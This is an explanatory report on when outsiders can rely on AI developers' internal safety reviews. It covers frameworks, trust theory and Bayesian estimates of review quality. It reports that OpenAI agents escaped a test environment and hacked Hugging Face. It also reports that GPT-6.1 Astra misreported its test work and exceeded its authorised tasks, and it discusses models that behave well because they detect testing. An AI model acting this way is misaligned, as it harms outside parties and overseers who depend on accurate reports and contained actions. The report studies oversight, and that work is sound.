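# When outsiders can trust an AI developer's internal safety reviews

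## What happens in a developer's internal safety review, and who relies on it?

In this report, a developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has an internal review procedure, a fixed set of steps for deciding whether a model may continue training, whether the company's own staff may use it and whether customers may have it. The rules for that procedure are in a safety framework, a published document that sets danger thresholds, lists the safeguards each one requires and states who decides. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance.

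Some developers also write risk reports, which assess the risks their models pose and the safeguards in place. An outside reviewer is any person or body that examines a developer's models or practices but isn't employed by the developer. Some outside reviewers carry out audits in the strict sense, which means that someone independent examines claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A chemist who spends a week trying to get weapon recipes out of a model is an outside reviewer, but her work isn't an audit.

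Most people affected by these decisions see only a verdict and a summary. Anthropic reportedly acknowledges this difficulty in its 2026 constitution for Claude, the public document that describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have, and says it wants its internal mechanisms to be easier for outsiders to trust. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company hopes that outside reviewers' judgments will carry weight with the public, but it concedes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews and calls its own arrangement an experiment.

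### One decision, from threshold to release

OpenAI's decision about a model named Astra in late summer 2026 is convenient to follow because the company publicly explained parts of it.

An internal safety review starts with a capability threshold. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines two. The published version is version 2, from April 2025, though *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an eWeek article, reported that OpenAI was preparing another by August 2026. A model reaches "High" capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. Under the framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model also needs them during development, when people outside the company may not know that the model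 exists.

The developer then tests the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that the company first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, ran more evaluations, and concluded that it did. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to break into a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

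Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold usually takes judgment as well as test scores. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted in the same notice that it was finding such conclusions harder to reach with confidence and that the assessments behind them were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic 2026). Outsiders can't learn from the test scores alone how the developer made that judgment.

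Next, the company has to show that its safeguards match the danger. OpenAI told journalists at a briefing that it had made Astra less willing to comply with harmful cyber requests and planned to monitor it for signs that it had broken through its safeguards, according to a syndicated report in Business Standard, *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said the extra measures might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

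OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members are safety leaders from different teams, reviews whether such safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend deployment, or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can go against the group's advice. The Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, provides oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the most recent account of these roles, says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. An outsider can't tell from that sentence which determinations reach either body.

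The company planned to give only a limited group access to Astra at first. Reporters heard the verdict, the criteria and an outline of the safeguards. The published account of their call does not include what the advisory group recommended or whether any member disagreed. The procedure can also lead the company to withhold a model, at least for a time. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra and cites it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

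### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the work

Under version 3.4 of its policy, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic builds its formal review around a risk report that it publishes every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. A new model also gets a system card, a separate document that describes its capabilities and safety tests. If a newly released model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must also publish an analysis of the new model's risks.

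Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft a risk report, which covers both capabilities and safeguards. An earlier version of the policy called for separate reports on each. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The draft and their criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development or deployment.

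The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up with the power to choose some of its directors, learn of the decision after it has been made. Both receive the report and the internal criticism. Neither has a scheduled vote unless Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the trust must each explicitly approve the report. The board has more power than its place in the sequence suggests, because a board can dismiss a chief executive. The trust can require an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer.

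It also matters who can rewrite the thresholds. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. A good deal can hang on the wording, as the threshold for automated AI research shows. Anthropic counts this threshold as met in either of two situations:

- its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five;
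- the company observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

"Double" means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain overall, then a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway progress.

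Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in a 10 November filing for its stock market listing that Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But an investor who read only the filing and a customer who read only the system card would have formed very different impressions of where the company stood.

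Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no further precautions. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For levels that concern AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale use of the model by its own staff. The February 2025 version listed several internal councils that might give approval, but did not specify which would make the final decision.

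### Training runs and internal use

A model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The evidence for these reviews differs by stage. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies on containment and monitoring, and it considers training frontier models without live internet access the responsible course. Once employees start using a model for practical work, more depends on how the model itself behaves.

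Anthropic's risk reports must cover an internal model if the company determines that the model's risks from misalignment (roughly, pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or from automated research could significantly exceed those in an earlier report. This includes, at a minimum, any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic has not yet publicly analysed risks of that size, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The public may therefore hear about a risky internal model a month after Anthropic has identified it, and the 30 days start only when the company decides that the model qualifies.

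On 30 November 2026 Anthropic added a further check, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. The company chose these measures at the time. In its first framework, it had promised to pause whenever safeguards fell behind, but the 2026 version no longer makes that promise unconditionally. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the measures, that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when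 something looks wrong.

### Who relies on the outcome

A person who uses a chatbot relies on the developer's review, probably without knowing it happened, though they can read the system card and the public risk report. A business that builds the model into its own product has more at stake because it is responsible to its own customers. A large business may be able to negotiate assurances in its contract, but otherwise it relies on much the same documents. An insurer that covers such a business has to price the risk using those documents and whatever the applicant tells it.

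Governments can compel disclosure where the law allows, and developers have begun to write documents with these laws in mind. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Investors have also become an audience, and sometimes get franker material than users do. Before its stock market debut, Anthropic warned investors that it had not always immediately noticed a significant acceleration in its model development and might miss one again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a report by the technology site TechCrunch.

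Frontier developers are also outsiders to one another's safety work, even when they need to judge it. Anthropic promises to delay a model until its precautions are as good as its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. To keep that promise, Anthropic must know how good its competitors' safety work is, and it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information.

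The wider public bears the consequences whether or not it uses the products, and sees the public version of the risk report. Apart from the decision-makers, staff see the most. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report, and others with regular clearance receive one with minimal redactions. An outside reviewer may also see more than the public does. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the research organisation METR (2026) worked from a private version of the August 2026 report and extensive other non-public data, though Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published.

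### Why the reasoning stays inside

The most obvious reason for secrecy is security. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would help someone trying to make one, and a full account of the safeguards would help anyone trying to get past them. This is a strong reason to withhold technical detail. If two of nine reviewers voted no, though, security would be a much weaker reason to withhold that fact, because an attacker couldn't use it.

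Developers also withhold evidence to protect trade secrets. Evidence about a model's risks can reveal its size, its cost or how the company trained it, which would be valuable to competitors. In September 2026, OpenAI offered outside evaluators access proportionate to their task, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits, as Punto Informatico reported in *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. Anthropic gives similar reasons for redacting its risk reports, and adds personal privacy and contracts with third parties. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that the justifications will often be very general.

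Legal privilege usually lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential, even in court, but the company may lose that protection if it shows the advice to somebody else. A safety review that discusses liability is likely to contain such advice. Anthropic reserves the right to withhold material even from its chosen outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger privilege, though it expects such cases to be uncommon.

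People may also be less candid in writing if they expect their doubts to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Anthropic asks its staff to criticise each draft risk report and passes the criticism to the chief executive, the board and the trust, but it does not require the report to include that criticism. Leaving it out is a real loss to outsiders, because it is probably the closest thing on paper to the reviewers' own reasoning.

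Finally, there is a great deal of material, and somebody has to choose what to publish. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment alone runs to more than sixty pages, while the passage on how the company reviews a model before internal deployment takes up about one page.

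## How does trusting a process differ from trusting the people who run it?

An outsider who can't see the reasoning behind a safety decision can still ask about the people who made it and the procedure they followed, but a good answer about one doesn't settle the other. Philosophers have written mostly about trust in people, and at least one doubted that we need the idea of trusting an organisation. Sociologists have paid more attention to how strangers manage to deal with one another.

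Relying on a person or a process means expecting it to perform and acting on that expectation, whatever one thinks of the motives involved, as commuters do with trains. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they disagree about what else it requires.

### What trust adds to reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their goodwill, which makes betrayal possible. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never kept his routine for their sake. They would only have been wrong about what he would do.

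Baier also imagines a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there after they stop trusting the people around them. They count on the shopkeeper's wish for profits and on security guards to deter poisoners. Baier writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." Similarly, an outsider who thinks a developer's executives care only about the share price can still rely on their safety review, provided a bad release would hurt the share price enough and the executives know it.

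On Baier's account, to trust someone is to leave something you care about in their hands, with some discretion over how to look after it. That discretion has limits, so a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. In *Trust*, her later Tanner Lectures, Baier says trust includes a belief in the other person's competence as well as their goodwill.

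In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest. Under what he called "encapsulated interest", I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests into account. This fits a developer's large business customers quite well but the general public badly. It gives the weakest grounds for trust to the people who get least in return for the risk. Someone who has never used the product, but who would die in a pandemic it helped to start, has no relationship with the developer for the developer to value.

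Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, thought trust depended on commitments rather than motives. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but declining to rely on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. A coworker may come to rely on the leftovers, but this isn't trust, because the colleague has made no commitment to share them.

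This account is the easiest of the three to apply to developers, because a safety framework consists largely of written commitments. It also distinguishes breaking a promise from openly withdrawing one, which critics tend to conflate. Breaking a promise lets people down, whereas a developer that openly withdraws one, as Anthropic did with its unconditional pledge to pause, leaves outsiders with less to trust it for. Withdrawal can still wrong somebody, such as an employee who took the job because of the promise, but an outsider who reads the new version at least knows what the developer still promises.

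### Whether a company is the kind of thing one can trust

Baier's and Hawley's accounts of trust both start from individuals, and Baier later said hers could not easily cover organisations. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley tentatively concluded that we would lose very little if we stopped talking about trustworthy groups and spoke only of reliable ones.

Hawley compared a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. A pressure gauge doesn't vouch for the pressure, but we can hold its designers, operators and maintainers responsible for its accuracy. Similarly, the people who contribute to a company's report can each be trustworthy or untrustworthy in their own jobs, even if none of them personally vouches for the conclusion. When a company misleads people, Hawley would redirect their anger from the company to the individuals responsible. They can resent those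 individuals without knowing who they are, just as you can resent whoever scrawled graffiti on your front door.

Hawley also pointed out that individuals have no general duty to be reliable, which is why we need a special word for the cases where they do. She said we can simply demand reliability of institutions, or "at least" of public ones. Frontier developers are private companies, so what they owe strangers depends on the law and what they have promised.

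Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replied using Hawley's own idea of commitment. Companies make commitments and have some capacity to act on them, so we can trust a company by judging its commitments and capacity favourably. He thought this still distinguished trust from reliance. A corrupt politician may rely on weak courts to keep him out of prison, but it would be odd to say that he trusts the courts. Bennett largely conceded Hawley's point about resentment, and defended group trust without appealing to resentment.

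He also objected to the comparison with a machine, because companies can choose their words to mislead. Suppose residents suspect a local factory of polluting the water. They can take the company's word, study the evidence it gives to the regulator, or test the waste water themselves. With an AI model, the nearest equivalents are to believe the announcement, read the evidence in the risk report, or test the released model. Testing works better for the water, because testing a released model can reveal that it is dangerous but not whether anyone on the review panel had said so.

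An outsider can decide whether to rely on an approval without settling this dispute, because on either view she needs to know how often the company's statements turn out to be true. The dispute matters more after a bad approval. If Hawley is right, an apology from "the company" does not establish who designed the review, ran it or skipped part of it.

### Depending on experts

Most readers couldn't judge the science in a safety review even if they had the full transcript. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that this is normal for anyone who knows much at all. As Almassi (2007) recounts in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Hardwig observed that he believed many things for which he had no evidence. He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but no one has the time or ability to do it for all.

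Hardwig argued that a layperson can have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons. This is less than having the expert's reasons, but relying on it is often more rational than trying to work the matter out alone. He applied the point to experts too, using a physics paper with 99 authors, each of whom depended on the others' work. A developer's reviewers depend on each other in the same way. The member of a safety panel who understands cyberattacks probably takes a colleague's word about biological viruses. So an outsider who relies on the panel also relies on its members' trust in one another.

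Choosing which expert to believe is harder when experts disagree. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. They work unevenly on an internal safety review:

- **The arguments.** A novice may not follow the technical claims, but she can notice which expert answers objections and which one dodges them. An internal review usually gives her no exchange to watch.
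- **Agreement among other experts.** Numbers help only if the others would have noticed a mistake. A follower who would have agreed with the leader whatever the leader thought adds nothing.
- **Credentials and appraisals by other experts.** These are often public for a well-known safety lead, and unavailable for an unnamed panel.
- **Interests and biases.** Reviewers on the developer's payroll, perhaps with shares, have an obvious one. That doesn't make them wrong, but it makes their approval less surprising.
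- **Track record.** Most people can't check an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can look up at the appointed hour and see whether the eclipse arrives.

Track record is generally the most promising of these, but it is the most disappointing for safety reviews. If a developer approves ten models and none causes a catastrophe, the reviews may have been good, or catastrophes may be so rare that ten careless approvals would usually have turned out fine. Smaller errors are better evidence of review quality, such as safeguards that the reviewers called adequate and that outside testers broke within a week.

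In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives a similar list. She argues that we should judge particular claims and commitments by evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. Polls about whom the public trusts are no substitute, because the public may be wrong. This evidence is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. In ordinary life we deal with this through repeated contact, but with distant institutions we need indirect evidence. O'Neill counts audit as one way of getting it, since an auditor reports on how well other people did their work.

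### How strangers came to rely on procedures

The sociologist Lynne Zucker described how indirect evidence of this kind became an industry. *Production of Trust* (1986), her study of American business between 1840 and 1920, distinguishes three sources of trust. People may trust those they have dealt with before or know by reputation. They may trust people who resemble them in background, family or religion. Or they may rely on formal institutions, such as professional licences, regulation, or an escrow agent who holds the money until both sides have delivered. Zucker argued that mass immigration, movement within the country and the instability of businesses disrupted the first two sources, and that institutions grew up to replace them.

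She calls the first source "process-based" trust, which is unhelpful here because she means trust built through a history of dealings. That is closer to knowing a person than to checking a procedure. Reliance on a developer's review procedure belongs in the same category as reliance on the licences and escrow agents.

Susan Shapiro, also a sociologist, studied what can go wrong with such institutions. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) is about people who, like investors, hand money or decisions to agents they don't know and can't watch. Societies protect these people with procedural rules, limits on who may enter a profession, inspectors, and arrangements that resemble insurance. Shapiro called these guardians of trust. AI safety has early, patchy versions of several of these protections.

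Outsiders who trust a safety lead rely on her character, her competence and her goodwill towards people she will never meet, while those who trust a procedure rely on its rules, the incentives to follow them, and records of what people did. A procedure can fail without anyone betraying that trust, but a lead who lies does betray it, and someone who bypasses the procedure may too. An auditor who has never met the reviewers can compare their files with the rules in a few weeks. Getting to know someone's character takes much longer, and that knowledge is hard to pass on to a million others.

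A disadvantage of relying on a procedure is that people can only write rules for dangers they have thought of. A conscientious lead may stop a release because of an odd test result that no rule mentions, while a panel that only checks whether the rules were followed may approve the same model.

### Can a procedure replace personal trust?

A process can't completely replace trust in the people who run it, because somebody has to apply it. A reader of Baier's paper suggested that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion. Baier answered that the authorities in Washington had sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day as a security precaution, so a child sent to post a letter there would have to decide what to do next. A reviewer who has to decide whether safeguards are "adequate" has much more discretion than the child.

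Developers can write tighter rules, but these also contain words that somebody must interpret, such as "plausibly" in Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

Tighter rules can even make the work worse. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her Reith Lectures, gives the example of hospitals that can shorten their waiting lists fastest by favouring certain operations, regardless of medical priority. She was describing what the accounting scholar Michael Power had named the audit explosion. Her alternative is "intelligent accountability", in which institutions keep some freedom to govern themselves and explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. This still requires judgement from both the people inside the institution and those who assess them.

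If an auditor checks the panel of assessors, somebody ought to check the auditor, and so on. O'Neill doesn't think this problem has a complete solution. In her view, "trust is needed precisely because all guarantees are incomplete." Shapiro, who was more pessimistic, argued that guardians create new opportunities for abuse because they too hold positions of trust. In her account, people often respond to a guardian's failure by appointing another guardian, so trying harder to control trust makes us more dependent on it.

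A fallible checker can catch mistakes even if no one has certified it, so the regress doesn't make checking worthless. If two reviewers each miss one in five serious flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one flaw in 25. If the second reviewer copies the first, both will miss five in 25, and the second adds nothing. If the second copies half the time and otherwise works independently, both will miss three in 25, so even partial independence helps. An outsider who relies on several such checks doesn't have to believe that every checker is honest and able, only that they are unlikely to all fail in the same way at once.

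This reply is weaker when every checker answers to the same chief executive, uses the same test results or would lose money from the same delay. It also depends on errors coming to light, because otherwise nobody learns which checkers are bad, and bad checkers have little to fear. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the victim was outside the company and had every reason to complain. A model that subtly spoils research inside the company might have no such victim, and a reviewer who wrongly approved it could keep a good reputation for years. The regress is therefore easier to tolerate for released products, which thousands of outsiders can probe, than for models used internally.

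### The same approval, given in two ways

Suppose a developer's head of safety approves a new model on her own authority. She has published in the field for fifteen years. At a previous company she delayed a profitable launch and nearly lost her job over it.

An outsider can learn a lot about a reviewer who signs a safety approval. He can read her papers, ask other experts about her, and find out how she behaved when honesty was difficult. Because she signed the approval, he also knows whom to question and, if necessary, blame. But he doesn't know whether she read the full test results or a two-page summary, what standard she applied, or whether she would apply the same one next month with a rival about to launch. She may also have approved under pressure. Her record makes that less likely, but it can't show what happened in this case.

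Now suppose that a panel of five approves the same model. The developer hasn't named the members, but it has published the panel's rules. At least two members must come from outside the team that built the model. Each must write down a verdict before hearing the others, and four must agree. A secretary files the evidence and any objections. The outsider knows how the review was supposed to work, and if an auditor has inspected the files, the outsider also has some evidence that the panel followed the rules. He still doesn't know whether the members are competent, or whether the same executive sets all their bonuses. How much either approval should lower his estimate of the danger depends on how often the same reviewers would have approved an unsafe model.

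If no auditor has inspected the files, the panel may give him less to go on than the lead did, because he at least knows the lead exists and has only the developer's word that the panel met or followed the rules. The advantage of a documented procedure depends on someone outside the company being able to read the documents.

Suppose an outsider trusts the person who leads a developer's safety reviews, and she resigns. Her judgement of the model she approved is still as good as it was, but unless she wrote down her reasons, nobody at the company can reconstruct them. She may have approved the model expecting a colleague to watch for a particular problem, and the colleague may now forget. For the next model, the outsider has to decide whether to trust her successor. The outsider will also wonder why she left, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from explaining.

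If one of the five panel members resigns instead, the developer fills the vacancy. The rules stay the same, and the new member can read the files to learn why the panel approved earlier models. This continuity is the main practical advantage of a procedure. But outsiders may never hear about the change, whereas the departure of a famous safety lead would have made the news. Over a year, the developer could replace all five members with more agreeable people without changing its published rules.

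A developer could restore some of that warning without naming anyone by publishing how many members had left the panel since the last approval and how many of them had objected to a decision before leaving. Outsiders would learn more if the developer named the members, but that would also expose the members to lobbying and abuse.

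## When is an approval good evidence if the reviewers' reasoning stays private?

An outsider could use a safety approval as evidence without seeing the reviewers' reasoning if she knew how often they approve safe models and how often they approve unsafe ones. Similarly, patients act on a negative medical test without understanding the chemistry, because someone has measured how often the test misses the disease and how often it gives a false alarm. Reading the reviewers' reasoning would help the outsider estimate their two approval rates, but there are other ways to estimate them.

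### What one approval is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence. You count the cases that would have produced the evidence and work out what share of them are the cases you're worried about.

Suppose that 10% of the models proposed for release are unsafe, and that the reviewers approve 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. These numbers are invented, like the others in this section's examples, and nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 900 are safe and the reviewers approve 855 of them. The other 100 are unsafe and the reviewers approve 20. So 20 of the 875 approved models are unsafe, and an outsider who hears of an approval should lower her estimate of the danger from 10% to 2.3%:

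0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.023

Now suppose the review is a formality. The reviewers send back one proposal in twenty for missing paperwork and approve the rest, so they approve 95% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones. Of 950 approved models, 95 are unsafe, the same 10% as before the review. The company's announcement could be identical in both cases.

An approval from stricter reviewers can be weaker evidence of safety. If reviewers refused half of the safe models and still approved 20% of the unsafe ones, 4.3% of the approved models would be unsafe, compared with 2.3% for the original reviewers, who refuse far fewer models. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the approval rates for safe and unsafe models, and the conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thinks that half of all proposed models are unsafe should still estimate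 a 17% chance that a model is unsafe after the original reviewers approve it.

Outsiders usually don't know which kind of review they are seeing. If an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the review is a formality, she should expect it to approve 42.5 of the 100 unsafe models (70% of 20, plus 30% of 95). Either kind of review approves 855 safe models, so she should estimate the chance that an approved model is unsafe at 42.5 out of 897.5, or 4.7%. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) describes an earlier economic model of a similar situation, in which an interested party speaks through an intermediary and has some chance of influencing what the intermediary says.

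If somebody then checks the procedure, perhaps by sampling old review files, and confirms that it is real, her estimate falls from 4.7% to 2.3%, a difference of about 24 unsafe models in every 1,000 approved. The check may instead show that the procedure isn't real, which would send her estimate back up to 10%. Checking doesn't itself make any model safer, and the average risk across both possible results is still 4.7%, but it lets people act differently depending on the result. An insurer that won't cover anything above a 3% risk would have to turn down every approved model if it couldn't tell which reviews were real. With verification, it could cover the roughly two-thirds that had been through a real review.

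### Reviewers who miss the same things

Extra reviewers help most when their mistakes are unrelated. If a model needs approval from three reviewers who each miss 20% of unsafe models, and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of unsafe models will be approved (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

But suppose that in 10% of unsafe cases all three reviewers miss the danger for the same reason, say because they all read the same test report and the test didn't cover the dangerous ability. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so each must miss one in nine of the remaining cases. If they miss those independently, all three will miss the shared 10% plus 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.1%, for a total of 10.1%. That is more than twelve times the figure for fully independent reviewers. An auditor who scored each reviewer separately wouldn't detect the difference, because each one's miss rate is still 20%.

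If the three together still approve 95% of safe models, an outsider's estimate of the chance that an approved model is unsafe would be 0.09% with independent errors and 1.2% with the shared blind spot. With one reviewer, it was 2.3%. The two extra reviewers therefore roughly halve the estimated risk if they share the blind spot, though an outsider who assumed independent errors might think they had divided it by 24. A fourth or a tenth reviewer with the same blind spot would barely help, because the group would still miss at least 10% of unsafe models. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and allow for it when calculating how much a backup pump adds to the safety of a nuclear plant.

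Reviewers can fail to be independent even if they never talk to each other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Having reviewers write down their verdicts before they confer stops them from copying one another, but they may still share evidence, methods and working conditions, any of which can lead them all to the same error. When misleading evidence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. A model that behaves well because it recognises that it is in a test would produce this kind of evidence.

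The best measurements of shared error come from AI systems used as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten such judges, built from five small models, to pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation, the ten judges provided as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. Three far better judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the same formula, they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

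An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, especially when they come from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found little difference between top models from one company and top models from several, so getting a second opinion from another company's model may not help much. Adding weaker models to the strong ones roughly doubled the independent information. The mixed group was still less accurate than the three strong judges alone on one set of questions (91.5% against 93.3%), but it was more accurate on another set, about safety (71.3% against 68.0%).

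Human reviewers may differ from one another more than language models do, and nobody has run this experiment on a developer's safety panel. But human reviewers now rely on AI too. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Two teams that never speak to each other could make the same mistake because they used similar models to read the files.

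### Conditions for relying on an approval

In the example, outsiders can rely on an approval only if the 20% stays well below the 95% and they have some way to know that it does. Several conditions follow from this, and outsiders can check each of them at least partly without reading the deliberations.

The developer has to fix its criteria before it sees the results. Otherwise it can choose a standard that the model happens to meet, and the approval rate for unsafe models will rise towards the rate for safe ones. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a prosecutor who mainly wants convictions. A judge has little reason to listen to him unless he can commit in advance to how he will gather evidence and to disclosing whatever he finds, in which case his evidence is informative despite his bias. Outsiders can check this condition by comparing the safety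 framework in force when testing began with the one the developer cites in its approval. The developer should explain any change, though a change may be innocent. Anthropic's July clarification of its threshold for automated research, for instance, made the threshold harder to meet. Even if the framework stays the same, vague criteria let the developer decide after testing what counts as meeting them.

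The reviewers also need complete inputs. Drug companies register some trials in advance and must report them, but after approval they can run further trials without registering them first. The same paper cites Merck, which delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Even a careful panel can approve a dangerous product if its file is incomplete, and doctors who suspect that companies hide bad results will discount honest companies' results too. With AI models, the missing material may come from earlier in development. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier.

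A developer could let outsiders check for gaps by publishing a list of planned tests and later stating how many it had finished, dropped or repeated. Reviewers could say what they asked for and didn't get. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits it worked under inside OpenAI, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Reviewers must be able to refuse, and outsiders need to know that they have done so. For the outsider who put the chance that the review is a formality at 30%, one approval raises it only to 32%, because genuine reviews and formalities both approve most of what they see. Ten approvals in a row raise it to 49%. A single refusal cuts it to 15% and lowers her estimate of the danger after the next approval from 4.7% to 3.5%. An unbroken run of approvals doesn't necessarily mean the review is a formality, though, since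 teams that expect a refusal may never submit the model. A developer could publish how many proposals its reviewers had refused, delayed or sent back for changes, without explaining any of those decisions.

Outsiders saw a refusal in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done in tests, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. How reassuring the refusal is depends partly on OpenAI's motives. The company had some commercial reason to hold the model back, since a product that misreports its own work would also annoy paying customers, but the decision was expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came a day before OpenAI's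 developer conference and that users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but still thinks it naive to rely on any private company to make such calls, given the incentive to have the best model on the market.

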